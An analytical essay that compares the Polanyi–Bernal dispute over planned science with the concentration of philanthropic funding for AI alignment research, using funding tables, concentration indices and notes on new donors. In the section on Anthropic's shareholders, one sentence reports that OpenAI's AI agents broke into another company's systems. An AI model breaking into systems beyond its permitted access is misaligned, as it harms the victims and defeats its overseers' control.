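# Concentrated philanthropic funding of alignment research compared with planned science

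## What Polanyi and Bernal disagreed about

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A system that scores well in training may still pursue something else once people rely on it. Some researchers try to infer a system's aims from its internal computations. Others design ways for people to check work they could not have done themselves, or look for a mathematical account of what it means for a machine to have an aim. Each of these research agendas has its own assumptions, problems and methods, and researchers disagree about which will still work when AI systems are much more capable than the people overseeing them.

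Most of the philanthropic money for alignment research comes from a few donors, and one of them, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gives more than all the others together. The field therefore has something like a centre. One worry is that the centre will back too few approaches, shut out people who disagree with it and get the priorities wrong. Another view is that an urgent problem calls for a centre, because somebody should direct researchers to the problems that matter most.

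From the late 1930s onwards, British scientists had a version of this argument about planned science, in which a central authority chooses research problems to serve social goals. J. D. Bernal (1901–1971), an Irish-born crystallographer and committed Communist, wanted more of it. He had started Dorothy Hodgkin and Max Perutz on the work that led to their Nobel Prizes. Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian who had qualified in medicine and then become a physical chemist in Berlin, opposed it entirely. In 1933 he left Nazi Germany for Manchester, where the university later created a chair in social science for him.

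### Bernal's case for organising science

Bernal published an essay called *The Social Function of Science* in 1938 and a much longer book with the same title in January 1939. The essay (Bernal, 1938) starts with starvation, disease, slavery and war, evils that people once took for facts of nature. Bernal thinks they persist only because political and economic systems are out of date. He says farming and industry could already feed everyone, with nobody needing to do more than three or four hours of disagreeable work a day.

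That premise is about politics and gives no reason to direct research, since the knowledge already exists. Bernal's next premise gives one. Some evils look irremediable, including much disease and the need for unpleasant work of any kind, but he sees good grounds to think that "a serious and economically well-supported scientific drive" could find their causes and remove them. He considers leaving such research without money only one step away from leaving people without food. If alignment research fits into Bernal's scheme, it belongs with this research, because it addresses harms that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

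Bernal also argues that science does not stay neutral when nobody steers it. In his view, scientists who are unaware of their social importance become tools of whoever is driving events and lose the spirit of free inquiry. He therefore concludes that science implies "conscious control of the whole of social life".

The essay doesn't argue that uncoordinated research is wasteful, and the case for planning needs that argument. If scientists left to themselves would get round to the important problems anyway, an organiser would have nothing to do. The book partly supplies the argument. The physicist Athene Donald quotes from it in a post for the blog site Occam's Typewriter, *How Much Does the Scientific Ecosystem Change over Time?* (2025). One passage describes how a branch of research gets its backing in England: "Somebody who knows the Prime Minister suggests that something might be done".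 According to another, the pressure to publish burdens the literature with "masses of useless papers", because a young researcher's future depends on the bulk of his output as much as on its quality. These complaints are fair, and Donald thinks that both still apply, but they are about patronage and incentives, and a planning board could suffer from problems with either.

Pielke's *In Retrospect* (2014), a reassessment of Bernal's *The Social Function of Science* after 75 years, reports that Bernal saw usefulness as the central objective of science and the reason for the state to fund it, and that he thought science fulfilled its function by supporting a centrally planned society. Bernal also included, as an appendix to the book, the manifesto of the Association of Scientific Workers, a body in which he was prominent. One of its aims was that research "should be directed primarily to the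 improvement of the conditions of life".

The end of Bernal's 1938 essay, however, suggests that he did not want scientists under command. He writes that scientists collaborate because each knows that his work depends on that of his colleagues, without a superior authority forcing them to and without blindly following a leader. Among them, he says, "Not orders, but advice, determine action." Pielke quotes the line "science is communism" as a sign of how controversial the book was. The line also appears in this passage of the essay, where it describes people who willingly serve a common purpose while keeping "the individuality of their achievements". Bernal also grants that making discoveries lies outside scientific method proper, and he expects science to supply a stream of unpredictable changes in technique.

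Bernal proposes advising researchers on which problems to pursue, and he does not think that a ministry could order discoveries. But he does not explain in the essay who gives the advice, how the adviser knows which problems are ripe, or what happens to a researcher who declines it.

### Polanyi's argument from the jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi began attacking Bernal's programme soon after the book came out, and was active in the Society for Freedom in Science, a group founded in 1940 by scientists who opposed planning. He published his best-known statement, *The Republic of Science*, in 1962, when he thought the movement for planning had largely faded. He begins it by asking whether scientists who each choose their own problems are working together at all.

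Polanyi tests whether the members of a group coordinate by asking whether isolating them would change their total output. People shelling peas would shell just as many in separate rooms, and a chess team would do just as well, because its members play separate games. Isolated scientists would carry on for a while with the problems that existing knowledge suggested, but those would run out. Without news of what others had found, no new problems of any value would arise, and science would stop. Scientists therefore do coordinate, by reading one another's published results and choosing their own problems in light of them. Polanyi calls this mutual adjustment.

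Polanyi uses a jigsaw puzzle to illustrate why this works so well. Suppose many helpers have to finish a very large puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces equally among them fails, because few of the pieces in any one pile will fit together. Giving every helper a full duplicate set is only a little better, since the group will hardly outdo its best member. The helpers succeed by working on the same puzzle in sight of one another, so that whenever one fits a piece, the rest immediately look for the next step it makes possible.

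Polanyi uses the example of a group of helpers assembling a jigsaw puzzle. Nobody knows the finished picture in advance, so they can only work step by step, and the work goes best if the person most competent to take each step decides on it. Different helpers watch different edges of the puzzle and different lots of pieces. If a single authority directed them all, Polanyi argues, together they would be only as effective as the one person directing them. He holds that essentially the same is true of science, and that an authority which tried to direct scientists centrally would bring progress "virtually to a standstill".

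Suppose, for illustration, that twenty helpers are working on a jigsaw and each can try six pieces a minute. Working in sight of one another, they try 120 a minute. If a director must pick each piece before a helper may try it, and can pick only six a minute, all twenty together try six a minute, which one helper could do alone. But this result depends on the director deciding *every* step. A director who assigns five helpers to the sky and then leaves them to it slows the group very little, and may reduce crowding. The jigsaw argument is very strong against directing every step, but it hardly bears on assigning helpers to areas.

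The philosopher Márta Fehér makes a related objection in *Science and Liberalism* (1996). She says the jigsaw analogy shows at most that outside direction is unnecessary, not that it does harm. In her reading, Polanyi relies on other images to show the harm, mainly that of science as a living organism whose growth an outsider can only disturb. This seems a little hard on him, because his claim that a director's competence is limited already implies, if true, that direction does harm. She is right, though, that the analogy works only if the pieces of science fit together like those of a puzzle. Anyone working on a puzzle can see whether a piece fits, but in a young field, where people disagree about what would count as a solution, researchers may not learn much from a published result about where to go next.

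Polanyi also attaches a condition to his claim that independent initiatives give the most efficient possible organisation. The claim holds so long as each scientist is making the best contribution he can, one that nobody could improve on except by making him abandon his problem and "thus causing an overall loss to the advancement of science". Polanyi assumes here that moving a competent person off a problem of his own choosing is a net loss, and he measures that loss by the advance of science. Bernal could accept the argument up to this point and reply that he wanted to maximise something else.

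### Who decides what is good work

Mutual adjustment alone would not keep out bad work or show anyone which problems deserve the effort. Polanyi compares it with a market, in which prices let producers and consumers adjust to one another without a planner. Scientists have no prices, so he substitutes professional standards, which he groups under three headings.

Polanyi's first criterion for judging scientific work is plausibility. To keep out the work of cranks and bunglers, journals must often refuse a paper merely because its conclusions look unsound given current knowledge. His example is a 1947 paper by Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished Fellow of the Royal Society, who reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave up energies of as much as a hundred electron volts. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could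 find no fault in the experiment, but they didn't believe the result. None thought the experiment worth repeating, and as far as he could tell, they missed nothing by ignoring it.

Polanyi's second criterion, scientific value, combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of the subject. Physics is strong in the first two. Biology is less exact but compensates because living things are more interesting than inanimate ones. His third criterion is originality, which he measures by how much a discovery surprises other scientists.

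Polanyi wants the tension between these criteria. Plausibility and scientific value encourage researchers to conform, while the reward for originality encourages dissent. Scientists have to accept most of the prevailing view to get a hearing, but they earn the greatest honour by overturning part of it. Planck proposed his quantum theory in 1900, and it took eleven years to win final acceptance. Thirty years after that, his standing was approaching Newton's.

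No scientist understands more than a small part of science, so Polanyi argues that scientists apply its standards collectively. Each can judge their own speciality and some neighbouring work, whose specialists can in turn judge the work around their own. A crystallographer can assess some chemistry, for example, and a chemist some biochemistry. Chains of these overlapping neighbourhoods keep standards comparable even between astronomy and medicine, although no one person could compare the two. Polanyi calls the resulting shared judgement scientific opinion, and says it is "established between scientists, not above them". Through it, scientists control appointments, refereeing and textbooks, which gives them a great deal of power over each other.

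Polanyi argues that grants should also follow scientific opinion, with money moving from areas that yield little of scientific merit to those where science is advancing. He adds that the number of funders does not matter, provided each of them follows scientific opinion.

Polanyi does not claim that scientific opinion is always right. He accepts that it may discourage unorthodox work of great merit, or suppress it for a time, but he says "these risks have to be taken" because the alternative is a science full of cranks and dabblers. He thinks that where no sound scientific opinion exists, research stagnates and people build reputations on commonplace results or empty boasts. These passages complicate any reading of Polanyi as a champion of outsiders.

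### Where the disagreement lies

Despite their political differences, Polanyi and Bernal both describe scientists as cooperating without a commander, and both think that discoveries are unpredictable. They disagree about what that unpredictability implies. Bernal thinks that a society can still direct research towards its needs and expect to benefit. Polanyi thinks that society can "kill or mutilate" the advance of science but cannot shape it, because scientific advances come by unpredictable steps and their practical benefits, being incidental to those advances, are doubly unpredictable. He calls the aim of guiding science towards social benefit impossible, "and indeed nonsensical".

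Polanyi's argument is about pure science, and he says that he has set aside the large volume of work in industrial and government laboratories. Fehér treats the distinction between pure and applied science as the most important premise in his argument. Polanyi counts mechanics as pure because it has developed from the same basic ideas for four centuries, with each phase restating what came before as part of a wider truth. He counts lighting as applied because the candle, the gas burner and the incandescent lamp serve the same purpose but share only trivial principles. He holds that outside direction damages pure science. In Fehér's reconstruction, it does no harm to applied science and may even be necessary there, because the task already comes from outside.

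Bernal rejected the distinction. He called the ideal of pure science a form of snobbery, and the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin told Polanyi when they met in 1935 that it was a symptom of the inner conflict of capitalist society. Neither claim is much of an argument, but Fehér points out that Polanyi never proves the distinction either; he gives examples and relies on their plausibility. She cites the sociologist Robert Merton, whose study of seventeenth-century England showed how much military and commercial problems had contributed even to Newton's theory of gravitation. Polanyi could partly reply that he objected to deliberate central direction, not to the diffuse influence of practical needs. Even so, Newton's case makes it harder to believe that the problems of pure science come only from within science.

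Alignment research straddles this line. Its purpose comes from outside science, as with lighting, because people would want AI systems that do what their users intend even if the science behind them were dull. But achieving that purpose may require an understanding of learning systems that nobody has yet, and in that case progress is about as predictable as in basic physics. Readers who think the remaining problems are mostly engineering can accept Polanyi's whole argument and still find that little of it applies, while those who think the field lacks its basic concepts will find it close to decisive. The answer probably differs from one research agenda to another, so a general theory of science is unlikely to settle the matter.

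The historian Csaba Olasz, in *The Interconnectedness of the Social and Natural Sciences*, distinguishes Polanyi's objection to planning from that of his ally, the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek held that planning leads to tyranny. Polanyi had some sympathy with that view, but on Olasz's reading his main complaint was that planning is unfeasible. Hayek's objection applies only weakly to a foundation, which lacks the state's power to use force. For the same reason, Soviet genetics, where the state forcibly imposed Trofim Lysenko's false theories, is a poor guide to what a grant-maker might do wrong. Polanyi's objection concerns what one central planner can know, so if it is sound, it also applies to a private funder that directs research centrally.

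### The dangers, and how much of them is Polanyi's

Polanyi and Bernal disagreed about direction of science by the state, not by a private foundation, and neither wrote about alignment research. Applying their dispute to alignment funding is therefore an analogy, and there are good reasons to distrust it. Fehér concludes that most of Polanyi's arguments are convincing only against direct and intended state intervention, though Polanyi sometimes wrote as if they applied more widely. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, is more sympathetic. He thinks the warnings about economic influence on science deserve to be taken seriously today, but would moderate Polanyi's main conclusions. Polanyi's 1962 essay can supply three specific things to look for in the funding records, though some are more clearly his than others.

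Polanyi's worry about too few approaches was that science would lose independent initiatives, leaving a group of helpers no more effective than their director. This differs from the modern worry about "monoculture", a word he does not use. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety. In research, it means a field in which most effort rests on the same assumptions, so one error can defeat most of it. Polanyi feared that central direction would make science slow, but a monoculture can move quickly for years before its shared assumption fails. He also was not much of a pluralist about standards, since he wanted scientific opinion to be "strong and united".

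The complaint that dissenters are shut out is only partly Polanyi's. He expected scientists to turn some people away, and he accepted that they would sometimes turn away the wrong ones. He objected to exclusion by an authority that stands above scientists and answers to something other than their shared judgement. So he would not have been troubled merely because a critic of the dominant funder went without a grant. He would have wanted to know whether the critic's peers also thought the work poor, and whether the critic could seek funding elsewhere.

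Polanyi's own argument is that priorities set from the centre will be misjudged. The person best placed to see the next step is the one working closest to it, and no central body can collect what all those people know. Fehér quotes him as saying that no committee of scientists, "however distinguished", could forecast the progress of science beyond its routine extension. In his 1962 essay, Polanyi supports the point with two stories, one about the uses of relativity and one about the Royal Society's attempt to list neglected subjects.

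Bernal's argument also has to be changed to fit alignment research. The modern version has roughly four premises: advanced AI could do very great harm; research could prevent it; researchers left to follow their own interests will not do the necessary work in time; and somebody can identify that work well enough to assign it. Bernal argued for the first two premises with hunger and disease in place of AI. The deadline in the third is new, and it is relevant to the one exception Polanyi allowed, for emergencies in which scientists willingly turn to tasks of public interest. Bernal offered little support for the fourth beyond his confidence that honest, disinterested advice would follow the facts.

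Bernal might not have recognised his programme in the way alignment research is now funded. He wanted society to organise research, and he complained that in England a branch of science could depend on whether somebody knew the Prime Minister. A field that relies on the judgement of one wealthy foundation is centralised, as he wished, but it also keeps some of the private patronage he was trying to get rid of.

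## Who pays for alignment research, and how concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025. The other donors whose giving outsiders can estimate gave about $154 million in total. The estimates for 2026 are about $1 billion for Coefficient Giving and $780 million for the other donors. These numbers come from grant databases, announcements and, in one case, a job advertisement, and some of them are little better than guesses.

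| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026 (expected), $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 72% | 1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5% | 100 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 30 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 20 | 1% |
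| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 2% | no estimate | – |
| Manifund | 6 | 1% | 6 | under 1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 4 | under 1% |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | 1% | no estimate | – |
| Total | 554 | | 1,780 | |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. There is no 2026 estimate for two small funds. If they repeated their 2025 giving, the total would rise by $13 million and each funder's share would hardly change.

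Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's share. The index is 1 for a single supplier and 0.1 for ten equal suppliers. For 2025, Coefficient Giving's squared share is 0.52, Longview's is 0.01, and all other funders together add less than 0.01, so the index is about 0.54. For 2026 it is about 0.38. Both values are above 0.18, the threshold over which the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same concentration, which is 1.9 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026.

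### How far to trust the shares

Two weak estimates account for most of the fall in the index. Longview's $350 million is an estimate that doubles what it moved in the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on its plan to give away about $1 billion across all its programmes, and only part of the $250 million is for AI safety in the usual sense. The Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effect on young people. If model safety received a quarter of the $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be 63% and the index 0.45.

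Some of the rows overlap, but the sums involved are too small to matter much. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which trains people for AI safety work and now makes grants too, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made grants through Manifund. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, starts with money from Tallinn and from Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

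Missing money matters more, because the $400 million counts only the grants that Coefficient Giving publishes, and the list of funders leaves out some substantial donors, such as the Navigation Fund, which gave over $60 million to all its causes in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. This implies a rough total of $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, before Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical grants. If the true total for 2025 was $750 million, Coefficient Giving would still have given more than half of it. Its share would be 53% if other donors gave all the missing money, and 79% if the missing money was its own unpublished grants.

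All these totals cover AI safety, which is broader than alignment research and includes policy work and training. Coefficient Giving made a little over $140 million in technical grants in 2025, roughly 35% of its published AI safety giving. Most other funders do not publish a comparable split, so nobody can calculate a reliable concentration index for alignment research alone.

### How one donor came to dominate

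Nobody planned this concentration. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 and soon began working with the charity evaluator GiveWell. Coefficient Giving grew out of that partnership. It began funding AI safety around a decade ago, when few other rich people were interested in it, and continued to fund it afterward.

For a few months in 2022 the field had a second very large donor. The FTX Future Fund opened that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and people left their jobs to start organisations, counting on its funding. The exchange collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received the money they had expected. More people were now seeking grants from roughly the same amount of money as before the fund opened, and organisations that had hoped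 for two large donors went back to depending on one. By one estimate from early 2025, many AI safety organisations were getting around 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. It had stopped funding several kinds of work in 2024, which left some other organisations short of money.

Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. For *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) spoke to Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity funding research on wild animal welfare. Shorb thinks effective altruists, who try to give where a donation does the most good, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The 2025 figures suggest that this has been hard to avoid in AI safety.

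Coefficient Giving calls its own share of the funding "concentrated", says that other donors could correct its blind spots, and admits that it was slow to expand technical grants when advances in AI made them more valuable. It also estimates that it can usually recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety dollar Good Ventures spends, partly because Good Ventures declines some good opportunities. The estimate appears in an appeal for new donors, but a gap close to that size would mean that one donor's preferences leave valuable work unfunded.

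### Adding governments and companies

Governments and AI companies fund alignment research alongside philanthropists. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the fund exceeds £27 million (about $36 million) and makes grants of £50,000 to £1 million in subjects from game theory to cognitive science. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of that. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million over several years into a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems.

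Government funding for technical AI safety research may have overtaken philanthropic funding around 2023, as some people claim. But philanthropy seems to have been the larger source of AI safety funding overall in 2025, unless the government total includes a great deal of general computer science. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million, then about $125 million, for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving's technical grants came to only about $40 million in 2024. However, the £100 million was a commitment rather than one year's spending, and it paid for testing AI models and building up a government team as well as for alignment research. By 2025 philanthropists were giving at least $554 million a year, over four times the whole British commitment.

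AI companies probably spend more on alignment than governments do, but the companies do not publish their totals. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its research on AI safety and interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) in-house because the work has commercial as well as public value. Another $246 million a year, from companies or any other source, would have reduced Coefficient Giving's 2025 share to half. That is the yearly cost of 246 researchers if each needed $1 million for pay and computing.

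The next table shows how much the answer depends on what one counts. Its figures for governments and companies are invented: one government spends $150 million a year, and three companies spend $300 million each.

| What is counted, 2025 | Total, $ million | Coefficient Giving's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 554 | 72% | 0.54 |
| Philanthropy and a government | 704 | 57% | 0.38 |
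| Philanthropy, a government and three companies | 1,604 | 25% | 0.18 |

Which row to use depends on the worry. Someone who fears a monoculture should count the companies, because their researchers are part of the field. The first two rows better reflect the funding available to an outside researcher whose agenda no company wants, since that researcher can't draw on the companies' internal budgets. OpenAI makes a similar point in explaining its grant. It says its own teams concentrate on methods that need advanced models and a lot of computing power, and it wants outsiders to do work that would still matter if today's dominant methods fail.

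Companies pay for some outside research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with several philanthropic funders, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The fund is less than 2% of what philanthropists gave in 2025.

### Concentration of judgement

Polanyi cared less about the number of funders than about whose judgement they followed, so on his view the number of people who independently decide what deserves support matters more than whose money it is. Few people make those decisions for alignment research. Three grant investigators at Coefficient Giving handled over $140 million of technical grants in 2025, or about $47 million each. (MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for trainee grantmakers, gives the team's total as more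 than $150 million.) Longview had six people making AI grants in November 2025. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

A shortage of evaluators also limits how much funders give. Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled in size between 2024 and 2025, and its grants grew from $40 million to over $140 million. The funder thinks the average dollar did about as much good as before. If so, good projects had been going unfunded because there were too few people to evaluate them, though it is still early to judge the new grants.

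Money can be more or less concentrated than the judgement about how to spend it. Suppose ten donors give $10 million each. The index for their money is 0.1, but if they all follow the same adviser's recommendations, the index for judgement is 1. This is plausible because Coefficient Giving advises more than twenty individual donors on AI safety in addition to Good Ventures. The Alignment Project has public, philanthropic and industry backers but one selection process, which OpenAI says its grant did not change. OpenAI's money let the fund support more of the projects that the institute's reviewers had already vetted.

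Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, but several people recommend how to spend it. Manifund spreads decisions furthest through regranting, which gives individuals a budget to award as grants on their own judgement. In 2025 it made 234 grants with $6 million, an average of about $26,000, while Coefficient Giving published 226 grants averaging $1.8 million. The field is therefore much less concentrated when measured by decisions than by dollars. A small grant is sometimes enough to find out whether a new idea is any good, but it will not pay for a laboratory.

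The first table mixes these cases. Longview's row represents many donors with one adviser, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's represents one main donor with several judges. Separating them would hardly change the index, because Coefficient Giving alone accounts for 0.52 of the 0.54. Even if every other dollar in 2025 had come from a different, independent donor, the index would still have been 0.52. But if Coefficient Giving had split its $400 million equally among three people who decided independently, the index for judgement would have been 0.19. Its three technical investigators are not that independent, because they are colleagues who share a strategy and a main donor. Still, the calculation suggests that a dominant funder could increase diversity of judgement more by dividing up its own decisions than small donors could by growing in number.

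Outside donors have a little more influence than their share of the funding suggests. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a grantee will not let Good Ventures provide more than half its budget, Good Ventures can give about one more dollar for each dollar the grantee raises elsewhere. The outside donor therefore helps decide where some of Good Ventures' money goes, but only among organisations that Coefficient Giving already wants to support.

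### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new donor and the hardest to classify. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing, which values its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations in December, so the first table's zero for AI safety looks right.

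The foundation has sped up its giving since then. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief of 4 December 2026, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. Much of this is for other causes. For example, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for life-science datasets. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* mentions a $25 billion commitment to health research and AI resilience combined, but the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. It seems to have only about two people working on AI safety grants. If they do give away $250 million in 2026, each will be responsible for more than twice as much as each of Coefficient Giving's technical investigators was in 2025.

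Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate pools of charitable money that depend on those shares. The first is Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which held stock worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The fund has no timetable for giving the money away and may never be a big source of alignment grants. Anthropic suggests the fund might support traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people, perhaps including workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

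The second pool belongs to Anthropic's staff, who have pledged an estimated $23 billion of stock. The company's matching contributions would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, some of the money may stay for years in donor-advised funds, where donors can recommend grants but never have to. The third pool is the 80% of their shares that the seven co-founders have promised to give away, worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its filing, Anthropic calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and most of the founders' shares could stay locked up for up to a year.

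Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). At the time, his estimate depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Pollard reports that Berger expects his organisation to grow but not to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

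The new donors will be less independent of one another than their number suggests, because much of their wealth is in Anthropic stock. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of about 10% that reduced the value of holdings belonging to the company's fund, staff and founders. Older donors have some of the same exposure. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna have moved their stake into a nonprofit. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, a safety organisation that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

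Donations from Anthropic's employees could make funding less concentrated or more so, depending on who decides where the money goes. Suppose they give away 5% of their $76 billion each year, matching money included, and a tenth of that goes to AI safety. That would be $380 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, and would bring the total estimated for 2026 to $2.16 billion. If thousands of employees each decided independently, the index would fall from 0.38 to about 0.26. If they all followed Coefficient Giving's advice, that organisation would decide where 64% of the money went, and the index for judgement would rise to about 0.45. Most of the employees have never made a large grant and will presumably want advice. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety, compared with 13 at Longview.

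## When paying for research amounts to directing it

Polanyi thought grants could come from "a few sources or a large number of benefactors" so long as each funder followed scientific opinion, so he would not have called a field planned just because one donor gives most of the money.

Polanyi had in mind a concentrated funder, the British state, which took over most of the cost of expanding the universities after the Second World War. The universities increasingly competed for the Treasury's approval, and Polanyi conceded that this competition did much to set the limits within which they could operate. But they still chose their own professors, each trying to outbid the others for the best candidates, and he thought those choices mattered more than the source of the money.

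Concentrated funding is different from central direction. Funding is concentrated when one or a few sources supply most of the money, and research is centrally directed when someone other than the researchers chooses the problems. If one foundation paid for every physics department in a country and always backed the candidates other physicists rated highest, funding would be highly concentrated, but the foundation would not be directing the research. If twenty small foundations paid only for work on batteries because the same consultant had advised them all, they would be directing research even though none of them was large.

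The shares and index values for AI safety funding therefore cannot show that anybody is planning alignment research. That takes a further argument, which might run like this:

1. A researcher whom the largest funder turns down cannot easily get the same money elsewhere.
2. The largest funder selects projects by its own view of what reduces the risk from AI.
3. The field has no scientific opinion, independent of that funder, which could correct its view.
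4. Researchers who want to be paid therefore lose the choice of problem.

### How hard the largest funder is to replace

Whether paying for research amounts to directing it depends mostly on how much money the researcher needs. Someone who needs $100,000 can ask several other funders that routinely make grants of that size. A laboratory that loses $5 million a year in funding will find it much harder to replace. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project as the fund's largest recommendation that year, and $500,000 of that depended on the group raising matching money from other donors. The laboratory would need two or three grants as large as the full $2,035,000 every year, from funders that rarely make them.

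Some large organisations do rely on several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. Governments also fund alignment research, but many researchers compete for the grants. UK AISI, the government institute that runs the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the project's first round and announced 60 grantees, about one for every thirteen applications.

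A defender of the present arrangement can reply that nobody is forced to work on anything. Universities, companies and governments all hire alignment researchers, so a researcher who dislikes one foundation's taste can work for them instead. This reply has become stronger in the last few years. Until recently, most academics thought AI safety was fringe. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, calls it a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

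But moving to another employer may only change who influences the choice of problem. Universities usually can't afford the computing power needed for work on the largest models. Companies can, but a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, mostly looking for anything unflattering. He said the reviews affected which projects people were willing to start.

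The reply shows that nobody coerces alignment researchers, which is true and important, but research can be directed without coercion. A chemist in an industrial laboratory can resign at any time, yet her employer still chooses the problems she works on. Polanyi left such laboratories out of his argument, but not because he thought their chemists were coerced. Bernal expected planned science to be guided by advice rather than orders.

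A funder's control over research is better measured by what a researcher would lose by refusing than by whether anyone is compelled. A professor with a permanent post who turns down a funder's preferred topic loses a grant but keeps her salary, while an employee of a nonprofit that gets 80% of its budget from one source may lose his job. The claim that the largest funder is hard to replace is therefore about right for large nonprofits but mostly wrong for tenured academics. It is also mostly wrong for small projects that one of the smaller funders would support.

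### Selecting by a view of risk

The largest funder chooses research by its own view of what reduces risk, and it says so openly. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes two scenarios that shaped the funder's choice of research areas. In one, AI systems of roughly human ability spread through the economy with goals that nobody intended them to have. In the other, AI systems far beyond human ability defeat the techniques that worked on weaker ones. Applicants might have to explain how their projects connected to these scenarios. Outside such calls, the funder usually finds grants through its own research rather than applications, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). This gives researchers fewer chances to propose a problem the funder has not thought of.

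A funder can't reasonably be called a central planner just for having a purpose. Read strictly, Polanyi would object to all of this funding, because he thought any attempt to guide research towards an outside purpose deflected it from the advance of science. But that objection applies equally to a cancer charity, to the British government's alignment fund and to every small donor who cares about AI risk.

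A funder's purpose matters more when that funder provides most of the money. A biologist with an unusual hunch about what causes tumours can look for a charity that shares it if there are twenty cancer charities that disagree, but if one charity has 72% of the money, her funding depends heavily on what that charity believes.

The source of the funder's views also matters. Open Philanthropy consulted technical advisers when it drew up its list of research areas. If those advisers represented what competent researchers in general thought, the list would be a record of scientific opinion, and Polanyi's condition would hold even with a single funder. That is possible only if alignment researchers have formed an opinion of their own that a funder could consult.

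### Whether alignment research has an independent scientific opinion

Polanyi described scientific opinion as depending on chains of specialists who can judge their neighbours' work. Alignment research can have a scientific opinion of this kind only if people in adjoining fields can judge it and do so. For that opinion to be independent, enough of those people must also have careers that don't depend on the same donor.

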